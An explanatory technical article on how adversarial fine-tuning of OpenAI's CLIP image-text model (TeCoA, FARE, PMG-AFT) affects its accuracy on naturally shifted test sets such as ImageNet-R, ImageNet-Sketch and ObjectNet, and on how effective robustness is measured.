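# Loss of CLIP's robustness to natural distribution shift under adversarial fine-tuning

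## What are zero-shot CLIP, natural distribution shift and adversarial fine-tuning?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that relates images to text, released by OpenAI in 2021. It can sort photographs into categories given only the categories' names, with no training on that task. It is also better than most image classifiers at recognising objects in sketches, paintings and unusual poses. But an attacker can make it misclassify almost any image by changing each pixel imperceptibly. The usual remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on attacked images. This training changes the same weights that CLIP relies on for sketches and paintings, so CLIP may lose some of its advantage on them as it becomes more resistant to attacks.

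### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a piece of text. Both embeddings have the same length, so they can be compared directly. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to predict which text belongs to which image.

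The training is contrastive, meaning that it works by comparison within a batch. Take $N$ images $x_i$ with their texts $t_i$, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the embedding of image $i$ and that of text $j$. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

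The left-hand term is small when an image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when a caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. The temperature $\tau$ sets how heavily the loss weighs small differences in similarity. The loss doesn't need hand-made category labels, which are expensive. ImageNet needed more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images, according to OpenAI's announcement post, *CLIP*.

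A trained CLIP becomes a classifier as soon as someone supplies class names. For each of $K$ classes one writes a short text, the prompt, such as "A photo of a dog", and encodes it. The predicted class is the one whose prompt lies closest to the image. In the notation of Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, with $\phi$ for the image encoder and $\psi$ for the text encoder, the rule is

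$$\hat{y}(x) = \underset{k}{\arg\max}\ \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

The cosine is the inner product of the two embeddings after each is scaled to length one. Classification by this rule is called zero-shot, and zero-shot CLIP is the original model used this way, with no further training. One template describes a class only roughly, so evaluators usually write the class name into several templates and average the text embeddings. The class embeddings are then fixed, and the prediction depends only on the image encoder. A change to that encoder therefore affects classification with any set of classes used later.

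CLIP comes in several sizes, and the two that matter most here are ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. ViT stands for vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches, and the final number is the width of each patch in pixels. ViT-L/14 classifies 74.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly in tests by Schlarmann and colleagues.

### Natural distribution shift and five ways to test it

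The ImageNet validation set holds 50,000 images from 1,000 classes (*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, 2024). An ordinary ImageNet classifier learns from photographs from the same collection effort, so its accuracy on this set reveals little about its accuracy on other kinds of image. A natural distribution shift is a change in the kind of images a model receives, not caused by an attacker. Researchers measure its effect with separate test sets, five of which appear often in the CLIP literature.

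ImageNet-V2 was designed to differ from ImageNet as little as possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection procedure. They searched Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period, gave paid annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the original instructions, and drew 10,000 images from those that passed. Classifiers' accuracy still fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to years of tuning on the old test set. The size of the shift is disputed. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* lists ImageNet-V2 among its in-distribution tests, and a later analysis traced much of the drop to statistical bias in how the images were selected, leaving about 3.6 points after correction.

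ImageNet-R (for "renditions") shows ImageNet's objects in media other than photographs. ImageNet's annotators had been told to collect only photographs. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) searched mainly Flickr with queries such as "origami", "tattoo", "embroidery" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the true examples and graduate students checked them again, which left 30,000 images in 200 ImageNet classes. The researchers limited the set to 200 classes because few annotators could tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, correctly classifies 92.1% of ordinary photographs in these classes but only 36.1% of the renditions.

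*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the usual way to evaluate a model on ImageNet-R. The model chooses only among the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, and its score is compared with its score on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, which is one reason the larger CLIP model can score 87.9% on ImageNet-R and 74.9% on the full ImageNet validation set. Those two scores therefore don't show that paintings are easier for CLIP than photographs.

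ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes with images that lack colour and most texture. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Haohan Wang and colleagues (2019) searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, limited the search to black and white, and took 100 results per class. They deleted irrelevant images by hand and, for classes left with fewer than 50, added flipped and rotated copies. The finished set has 50 images per class, 50,000 in all. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classifies 12.0% of them correctly. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are not fully independent tests, because Hendrycks and colleagues included line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch in ImageNet-R.

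*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes how researchers built ImageNet-A, a collection of hard images. They downloaded many images for each class from sites including iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, then removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), a final manual pass removed pictures with several objects. The resulting dataset has 7,500 images in 200 ImageNet classes. The word "adversarial" in the 2019 paper's title is misleading in this context because the images are unmodified. Since the researchers selected images that ResNet-50 got wrong, ImageNet-A is hardest for models that make similar mistakes and somewhat easier for models with a different training history.

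ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs of everyday objects, which Mechanical Turk workers took with a mobile app, varying the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint (*Complementary datasets to COCO*, 2022). The objects are mostly centred and unobstructed, which should help a classifier. Even so, Barbu and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in *ObjectNet*, report that performance drops by 40 to 45% relative to other benchmarks. ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. CLIP could in principle classify all 313, because it needs only their names, but it can be compared with ImageNet classifiers only on the 113 shared classes.

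A model's accuracy on any of these sets, called its shifted accuracy, tends to rise with its ImageNet accuracy. Researchers therefore often report effective robustness, which is how far a model's shifted accuracy exceeds that expected of an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy.

### Attacks, and why CLIP fails under them

An adversarial attack starts from one particular image and looks for a nearby image that the model gets wrong. The most common definition of "nearby" is the $\ell_\infty$ limit, under which the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$, the perturbation size. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, the attacker wants an image $z$ such that

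$$\underset{k}{\arg\max}\ \cos\big(\phi(z), \psi(t_k)\big) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 4/255$ allows each value to change by up to 4 in either direction. Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes at 2/255 as completely imperceptible, but say a user paying close attention could notice changes at 4/255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

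Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search for $z$. The attacker knows the model's weights, and can therefore compute how the classification loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. PGD moves the image a short step in the direction that increases the loss, and then projects it back inside the limit by trimming any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, write one round as

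$$x_{k+1} = P_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x_k + \alpha \nabla_{x_k} L(x_k, t, y)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $P_{B(x,\epsilon)}$ the projection. PGD-10 means ten such rounds.

A PGD attack with too few iterations or a poor step size can fail on a model that a better attack would break. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, guards against this by running several attacks that need no hand tuning. An image counts as robust only if all of them fail. The full version is slow, so some researchers run only part of it. Schlarmann and colleagues, for example, use its first two attacks with 100 iterations each.

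CLIP's measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. At $\epsilon = 1/255$, Wang and colleagues found that the original ViT-B/32 model kept an average of 17.4% robust accuracy over 16 datasets under PGD-10, but only 1.7% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, it kept 6.1% under PGD-10 and zero under AutoAttack. With slightly larger perturbations, robust accuracy is close to zero. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 0.0% on ImageNet for ViT-L/14 at both 2/255 and 4/255, and Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) measured 0.27% for ViT-B/32 at 2/255 in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*.

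CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial attacks partly because its contrastive loss compares unaltered images with texts and does not penalise large changes in an embedding caused by tiny changes in the pixels. Training on diverse images does not fix this, because the specific changes an attacker needs almost never occur by chance. A colour image at CLIP's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. The attacker can change all of them at once, each in whichever direction moves the embedding away from the correct prompt, so many tiny changes add up to a large shift in the embedding.

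### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial training tackles the problem by training on attacked images, and it has long been the main defence for image classifiers. Doing it from scratch at CLIP's scale would be extremely expensive. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed instead to adapt the finished model on a comparatively small dataset, in the hope that resistance to attacks would carry over to datasets absent from the fine-tuning. They called this property zero-shot adversarial robustness. Adversarial fine-tuning of this kind is a min-max problem:

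$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta; z, x, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights of the image encoder. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the altered image $z$ with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, the training program runs a few rounds of PGD against the current encoder for each batch, then updates the weights on the resulting images, so the attacks are updated as the model changes.

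The extra rounds of PGD take time, but Schlarmann and colleagues estimated that two epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning on ImageNet with 10-step PGD took only about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They also introduced a superscript for the perturbation size used in training, so TeCoA⁴ is a model trained with the TeCoA method at 4/255, and FARE² is one trained with FARE at 2/255. Attacks at test time can be a different size, and models trained at 2/255 are commonly tested against attacks of 4/255.

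### The losses of TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT

The three best-known methods solve the same min-max problem with different losses. All three freeze the text encoder and update only the image encoder.

| Method | What the attack maximises | What the training pulls the attacked image towards | Class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Classification loss for the correct class | The text of the correct class | Yes |
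| FARE | Distance from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image | That same embedding | No |
| PMG-AFT | Classification loss, as in TeCoA | The text of the correct class, the original CLIP's class probabilities for the same attacked image, and the current model's own probabilities for the clean image | Yes |

TeCoA, the method of Mao and colleagues, stands for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Despite the name, on a labelled dataset its loss amounts to ordinary cross-entropy, with the class prompts in the role of the classifier's final layer:

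$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

Schlarmann and colleagues raise two objections to TeCoA's loss. First, the sum in the denominator runs only over the classes of the fine-tuning dataset, so the loss does nothing to preserve an image's position relative to any other text. Second, cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so the length can change freely, which harms larger systems that use the raw embedding. The first objection matters less for the shift test sets above, because fine-tuning on ImageNet already uses the class names in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Any damage there must come from how the encoder now treats unfamiliar images.

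FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) is Schlarmann and colleagues' alternative. It does away with labels and texts altogether. With $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ for the original image encoder, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The unaltered image is itself one of the candidates for $z$, so a low loss also means that the new encoder has barely moved the clean image. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this preserves similarity to every possible text $t$:

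$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

The guarantee holds for all texts, but it is weak for any image where the right-hand side is large. Fine-tuning makes the right-hand side small for ImageNet photographs. The theorem does not imply that it will also be small for sketches or tattoos, which were not in the fine-tuning data.

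PMG-AFT, for Pre-trained Model Guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms that hold the model back. Let $p(z)$ be the current model's probabilities over the class prompts for image $z$, and $p_{\text{Org}}(z)$ those of the original CLIP. The loss of Wang and colleagues is then

$$L_{\text{PMG-AFT}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_{\text{Org}}(z)\big) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

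where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In this formula $\alpha$ is a weight and not PGD's step size, and Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. One detail is easy to miss: the original CLIP receives the attacked image here, whereas in FARE it receives the clean one. PMG-AFT thus treats as its guide a model that is itself vulnerable to attack, although the attack in question targets the current encoder and need not work as well on the original.

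Cui and colleagues analyse geometrically how matching embeddings differs from matching probabilities. All embeddings are scaled to length one, and $\Delta r$ is the drift of an attacked image's embedding from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. Matching embeddings penalises $\|\Delta r\|^2$, which weights all directions equally. Matching probabilities penalises drift, to a first approximation, only along the differences $s_i - s_j$ between the text embeddings of two candidate classes, with a weight proportional to the product of the probabilities that the original model gives them. Drift that doesn't change the contrasts between candidate classes is therefore not penalised, and most drift is barely penalised when the original model is nearly certain of one class. The analysis assumes that the original CLIP is given the clean image, so it applies only loosely to PMG-AFT.

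Two models called TeCoA may have little in common beyond the loss, because training settings and data vary between papers. Mao and colleagues trained TeCoA for ten epochs with 2-step PGD at 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results from two epochs with 10-step PGD and a different optimiser, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adopted their settings. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, which is far smaller and coarser than ImageNet. It has 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million images.

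### Two meanings of "robust fine-tuning"

In much of the literature on CLIP, "robust fine-tuning" means further training on unattacked images by methods that keep accuracy high under natural distribution shift. Elsewhere the same phrase, or a similar one, means training against attacks, and the "robust" CLIP in the title of Schlarmann and colleagues' paper is robust to attacks. The overlap causes confusion, and Xing and colleagues, who work on attacks, warn readers about it in a footnote. A model can have one kind of robustness without the other, as zero-shot CLIP does well on sketches but has almost no accuracy on attacked images.

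Papers on adversarial attacks often report accuracy under distribution shift, but they call it something else. Schlarmann and colleagues list ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch among their zero-shot datasets, next to collections of flower, car and satellite images. The label "zero-shot" fits poorly for a model fine-tuned on ImageNet, because every class in those two datasets is an ImageNet class and only the style of the images is new.

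## How is effective robustness measured, and why does CLIP have so much of it?

Accuracy under distribution shift tends to rise with ImageNet accuracy, so a high score on ImageNet-Sketch may show only that a model is good at classification in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues illustrated this problem with two hypothetical models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% under a shift, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate under the shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first. They proposed effective robustness to separate resistance to the shift from general accuracy.

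### The trend among ordinary classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and drew a graph for each shift. Each model is a point, with its ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis and its shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. Both axes use a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This scale stretches the ends of the range, so that going from 90% to 95% covers the same distance as going from 50% to 68%. On this scale, ordinary classifiers lie close to a straight line. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and nearly as good for ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$).

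The line gives the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary classifier whose ImageNet accuracy is $x$. With slope $w$ and intercept $b$, the expected accuracy is

$$\beta(x) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

and the effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above that expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

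The line is straight only on the logit scale, but $\rho$ is the difference between two untransformed accuracies, in percentage points. A classifier with no special resistance to the shift has $\rho$ close to zero.

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) fitted such a line to the ordinary classifiers that Taori and colleagues had collected, using each classifier's average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. They obtained $w = 0.76$ and $b = -1.49$, with a correlation of 0.99. A classifier with 75% accuracy on ImageNet has a logit of 1.10, so its expected logit under shift is $0.76 \times 1.10 - 1.49 = -0.65$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 34%.

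Before CLIP, few models rose far above the line. Taori and colleagues found that better architectures moved models along it, and that most robustness techniques did little on natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data than ImageNet, and even these gained only about 1 to 2 points on ImageNet-V2. Gains on ImageNet-R were larger, up to 29.1 points. Some adversarially trained classifiers were also well above the line there.

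### Relative robustness, and how the two measures come apart

Effective robustness alone can make a useless change look good, because a model can rise above the line while becoming less accurate on every test. Taori and colleagues therefore paired it with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. If $f'$ is the model $f$ after the intervention, then

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)$$

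Suppose that a model scores 75% on ImageNet and 55% on average over the five shifted sets, and that two kinds of further training change it in different ways. The line fitted by Crabbé and colleagues then gives these values:

| | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected from the line | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75% | 55% | 34.2% | 20.8 | |
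| After training A | 85% | 55% | 45.7% | 9.3 | 0 |
| After training B | 60% | 44% | 23.5% | 20.5 | −11 |

Training A leaves shifted accuracy unchanged, so someone who uses the model on sketches loses nothing. It still removes more than half of the effective robustness, because an ordinary classifier with 85% ImageNet accuracy would do better on shifted images than one with 75%. Training B lowers shifted accuracy by 11 points but barely changes effective robustness. Any training that lowers ImageNet accuracy, as training against attacks often does, risks the same result. In the collection of Taori and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on ImageNet and one trained against attacks of 4/255 scores 62.4%.

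### What zero-shot CLIP scores

Radford and colleagues, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), averaged CLIP's accuracy over seven natural shifts, the five above and two sets of video frames. All their zero-shot models were far above the line. The gap between their accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets was up to 75% smaller than for ordinary classifiers.

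Crabbé and colleagues later measured many of the same models on the five image sets. The last two columns of the table below come from applying their fitted line to the rounded accuracies they report, so those values could be off by about a point.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average shifted accuracy | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
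| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 75% | 35% | 34% | 1 |
| ResNet-50, zero-shot CLIP | 60% | 44% | 23% | 21 |
| ViT-B/32, zero-shot CLIP | 63% | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot CLIP | 75% | 72% | 34% | 38 |

The ViT-L/14 CLIP and the ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet are equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP is about twice as accurate on the test sets with natural distribution shift.

The average hides large differences between kinds of shift. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared CLIP with ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture, set by set:

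| Test set | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-B/32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.7% | 52.6% | 71.2% | 55.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1% | 60.5% | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8% | 22.8% | 33.6% | 31.4% |
| ObjectNet | 35.8% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 43.6% |

CLIP's lead is clearest on renditions and sketches, where it is more accurate than the ImageNet-trained model even though its ImageNet accuracy is about 15 points lower. On ObjectNet the two ViT-B/32 models are level, which still counts as effective robustness for CLIP because the other model is much better on ImageNet. Wang, Jia and colleagues write that CLIP has higher shifted accuracy than the corresponding ImageNet models on every natural shift except ImageNet-V2, but in their own figures for ViT-B/32,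 CLIP is also slightly behind on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

The advantage does not extend to deliberately altered images. The same researchers tested three synthetic shifts, including added noise and blur, and a range of attacks. On these tests, CLIP's accuracy was on average 11.8 points below that of the corresponding ImageNet models. Some of that gap reflects CLIP's lower ImageNet accuracy, and the researchers judged its effective robustness comparable to that of the ImageNet models. The gap was much wider under some attacks. Against NES, which queries the model without seeing its weights, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 kept 72.0% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, while CLIP's ViT-B/32 kept 41.0%. Because CLIP can read text in images, writing the name of a wrong class across the image also lowered its accuracy by an average of 34.7 points relative to standard models.

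### Training data as the source of the advantage

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, any of which might explain its position above the line. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

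The evidence on the number of images comes from earlier experiments by Taori and colleagues, who trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the line that relates ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy. More data of the same kind makes a model more accurate on both tests but doesn't change its effective robustness.

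To test the role of text, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural captions. They built such a dataset, ImageNet-Captions, by tracing 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovering their original titles, descriptions and tags. They trained one ResNet-50 on the images and captions with CLIP's contrastive loss, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend on most shifts, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

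These models are weak classifiers. The best one trained on natural captions alone reached 31.5% on ImageNet, so the experiment by itself is little evidence about models as accurate as CLIP. A second experiment kept diverse web images but removed most of the language. It used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues started with a ViT-B/16 trained on the images alone with SimCLR, which learns by matching differently altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept only the images that matched exactly one class (about 1.7 million, or 11% of the set), and trained the model on these as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions.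 The two models have similar effective robustness, although the classifier never had a text encoder.

The last two candidates, the prompts and the contrastive loss, didn't explain CLIP's effective robustness either. Varying the prompts in over a hundred ways, sometimes with random words around the class name, changed effective robustness only as much as mixing the model's answers with random guesses would have. Models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. That left the kind of training images as the main cause. Text matters indirectly, because captions let researchers train on varied web images that nobody has labelled.

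Results from Crabbé and colleagues fit this conclusion. They measured two CLIP ResNet-50 models trained on public datasets. The one trained on YFCC-15M scored 32% on ImageNet and 18% under shift, and the one trained on CC-12M, about 12 million pairs from a wider range of websites, scored 36% and 27%. From their fitted line, they estimated effective robustness at roughly 7 points for the first and 14 for the second, so the smaller dataset produced about twice as much. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) likewise found that changing the source of the pretraining data can improve effective robustness. They treat the number of samples as a confounder that the measure removes.

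### Sketches and paintings in the pretraining data

Fang and colleagues did not identify which property of web images matters. Varied photographs might teach a model to recognise objects in any style, or the model might learn from the many sketches, paintings and other renditions on the web. Wang, Jia and colleagues suspected that overlap between CLIP's training data and the test sets explained part of its performance. An earlier experiment had removed close matches to the test images from the pretraining data, and CLIP still did well. But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that over 11 million other renditions remained in that data. They then removed as many renditions as they could, including those that did not resemble a test image.

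They began with LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, and used a version with near-duplicates removed, which holds about 200 million images. An annotator labelled 19,000 of these as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether they preserved fine texture (natural) or had flat or simplified texture (rendition). The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there. This gave them LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They estimated that at least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images.

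Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained ViT-B/32 CLIP models from scratch on datasets of the same size. In the table below, the "mixed" dataset replaces 13 million of LAION-Natural's images with renditions, and the "random" dataset is an unfiltered sample of LAION. The natural average covers ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and one other set of photographs. The rendition average covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five other sets of drawings, paintings and graphics.

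| Training data, 57 million images each | Average on natural images | Average on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Mixed, with 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by almost half but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The standard rendition test sets contain some stray photographs. With these filtered out, the LAION-Natural model's average accuracy on renditions fell further, to 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on the random sample. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that it would persist at the scale of OpenAI's CLIP.

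Effective robustness changed in the same selective way. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the model trained on LAION-Natural moved much closer to the line for ImageNet classifiers. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it stayed about as far above the line as models trained on unfiltered LAION data. CLIP's advantage thus seems to have at least two sources. Its skill with sketches and paintings comes largely from training on such images, while its advantage on unusual photographs comes from something else in web data that this experiment does not identify. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, which contains many photographs and hardly any renditions, might affect the two differently.

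The strict thresholds excluded about 64% of the LAION images as ambiguous, and the researchers did not balance the objects shown in the two datasets. LAION-Natural might therefore differ from the random sample in more than style. Training on the mixed dataset gives scores on photographs that match those from LAION-Natural, which suggests that any such effect on photographs is small. But LAION-Rendition could still happen to contain more of the objects that are common in the rendition tests.

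### Limits of the measure

Effective robustness depends on the classifiers used to draw the line. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, trained only on ImageNet and without any technique aimed at robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet subsets of various sizes. Adding models trained on extra data would raise the line on ImageNet-R and lower the other models' scores. Values are not directly comparable between papers that use different lines or average over different test sets.

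The line is also least certain at low accuracy. The weakest standard model that Taori and colleagues list is AlexNet, at 56.5% on ImageNet, and anything below that requires extrapolation. A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse, as Fang and colleagues noticed in their prompt experiments. For example, an ordinary classifier with 75% accuracy on ImageNet and 34.2% under distribution shift is exactly on the line of Crabbé and colleagues. If it guessed at random on half of all images, it would score 37.5% and 17.1%, ignoring lucky guesses. The line predicts 13.3% under shift at that ImageNet accuracy, so the model would gain nearly 4 points of effective robustness. A small positive value in a model that has lost a lot of ImageNet accuracy is therefore weak evidence of real robustness.

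The classes must match as well. ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so Taori and colleagues computed ImageNet accuracy on the same classes as each shifted set. ResNet-50, for example, scores 76.1% on all 1,000 classes but 92.1% on the 200 in ImageNet-R. If a researcher fits the line to 200-class accuracies and then enters a model's 1,000-class accuracy, the predicted shifted accuracy will be too low and the model will appear robust when it isn't. Measuring every model's ImageNet accuracy on all 1,000 classes is less of a problem, and Taori and colleagues also made their graphs that way to check that matching the classes hadn't distorted their results.

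CLIP can take its class names from the test set, which complicates measuring its effective robustness. An ImageNet classifier has no "person" class, for instance, so on one of the video sets Taori and colleagues counted "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as person. Radford and colleagues instead gave CLIP each dataset's class names, which raised its average effective robustness by 5 points. The gain came mostly from a few datasets whose classes fit ImageNet's poorly.

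ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because its creators kept only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Ordinary classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, which is 0.5%. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two line segments that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy, and some later researchers left the set out. This bend is a problem for measuring CLIP's robustness because ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy, about 75%, is very close to it. A model that gains a few points of ImageNet accuracy there could lose much of its effective robustness on ImageNet-A without misclassifying any more images.

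A deeper objection is that ImageNet accuracy measures performance on familiar data for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which was trained on data from the web. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, testing both groups on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet accuracy was on the horizontal axis, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was replaced with accuracy on held-out YFCC images. In each case, the group that appeared more robust had low accuracy on the reference images, which were unfamiliar to it, so the line predicted low accuracy on ImageNet-V2 too, and the group exceeded that prediction.

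Shi and colleagues proposed predicting shifted accuracy from both references at once. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ its accuracy on the second reference set, the expected shifted accuracy becomes

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

This replaces the line with a plane. Both groups of models lay close to the same plane, and the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrank. The method needs a test set that resembles each model's training data. Such a set is hard to build for OpenAI's CLIP because OpenAI has not released the model's training data. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledged the problem and kept ImageNet as the reference.

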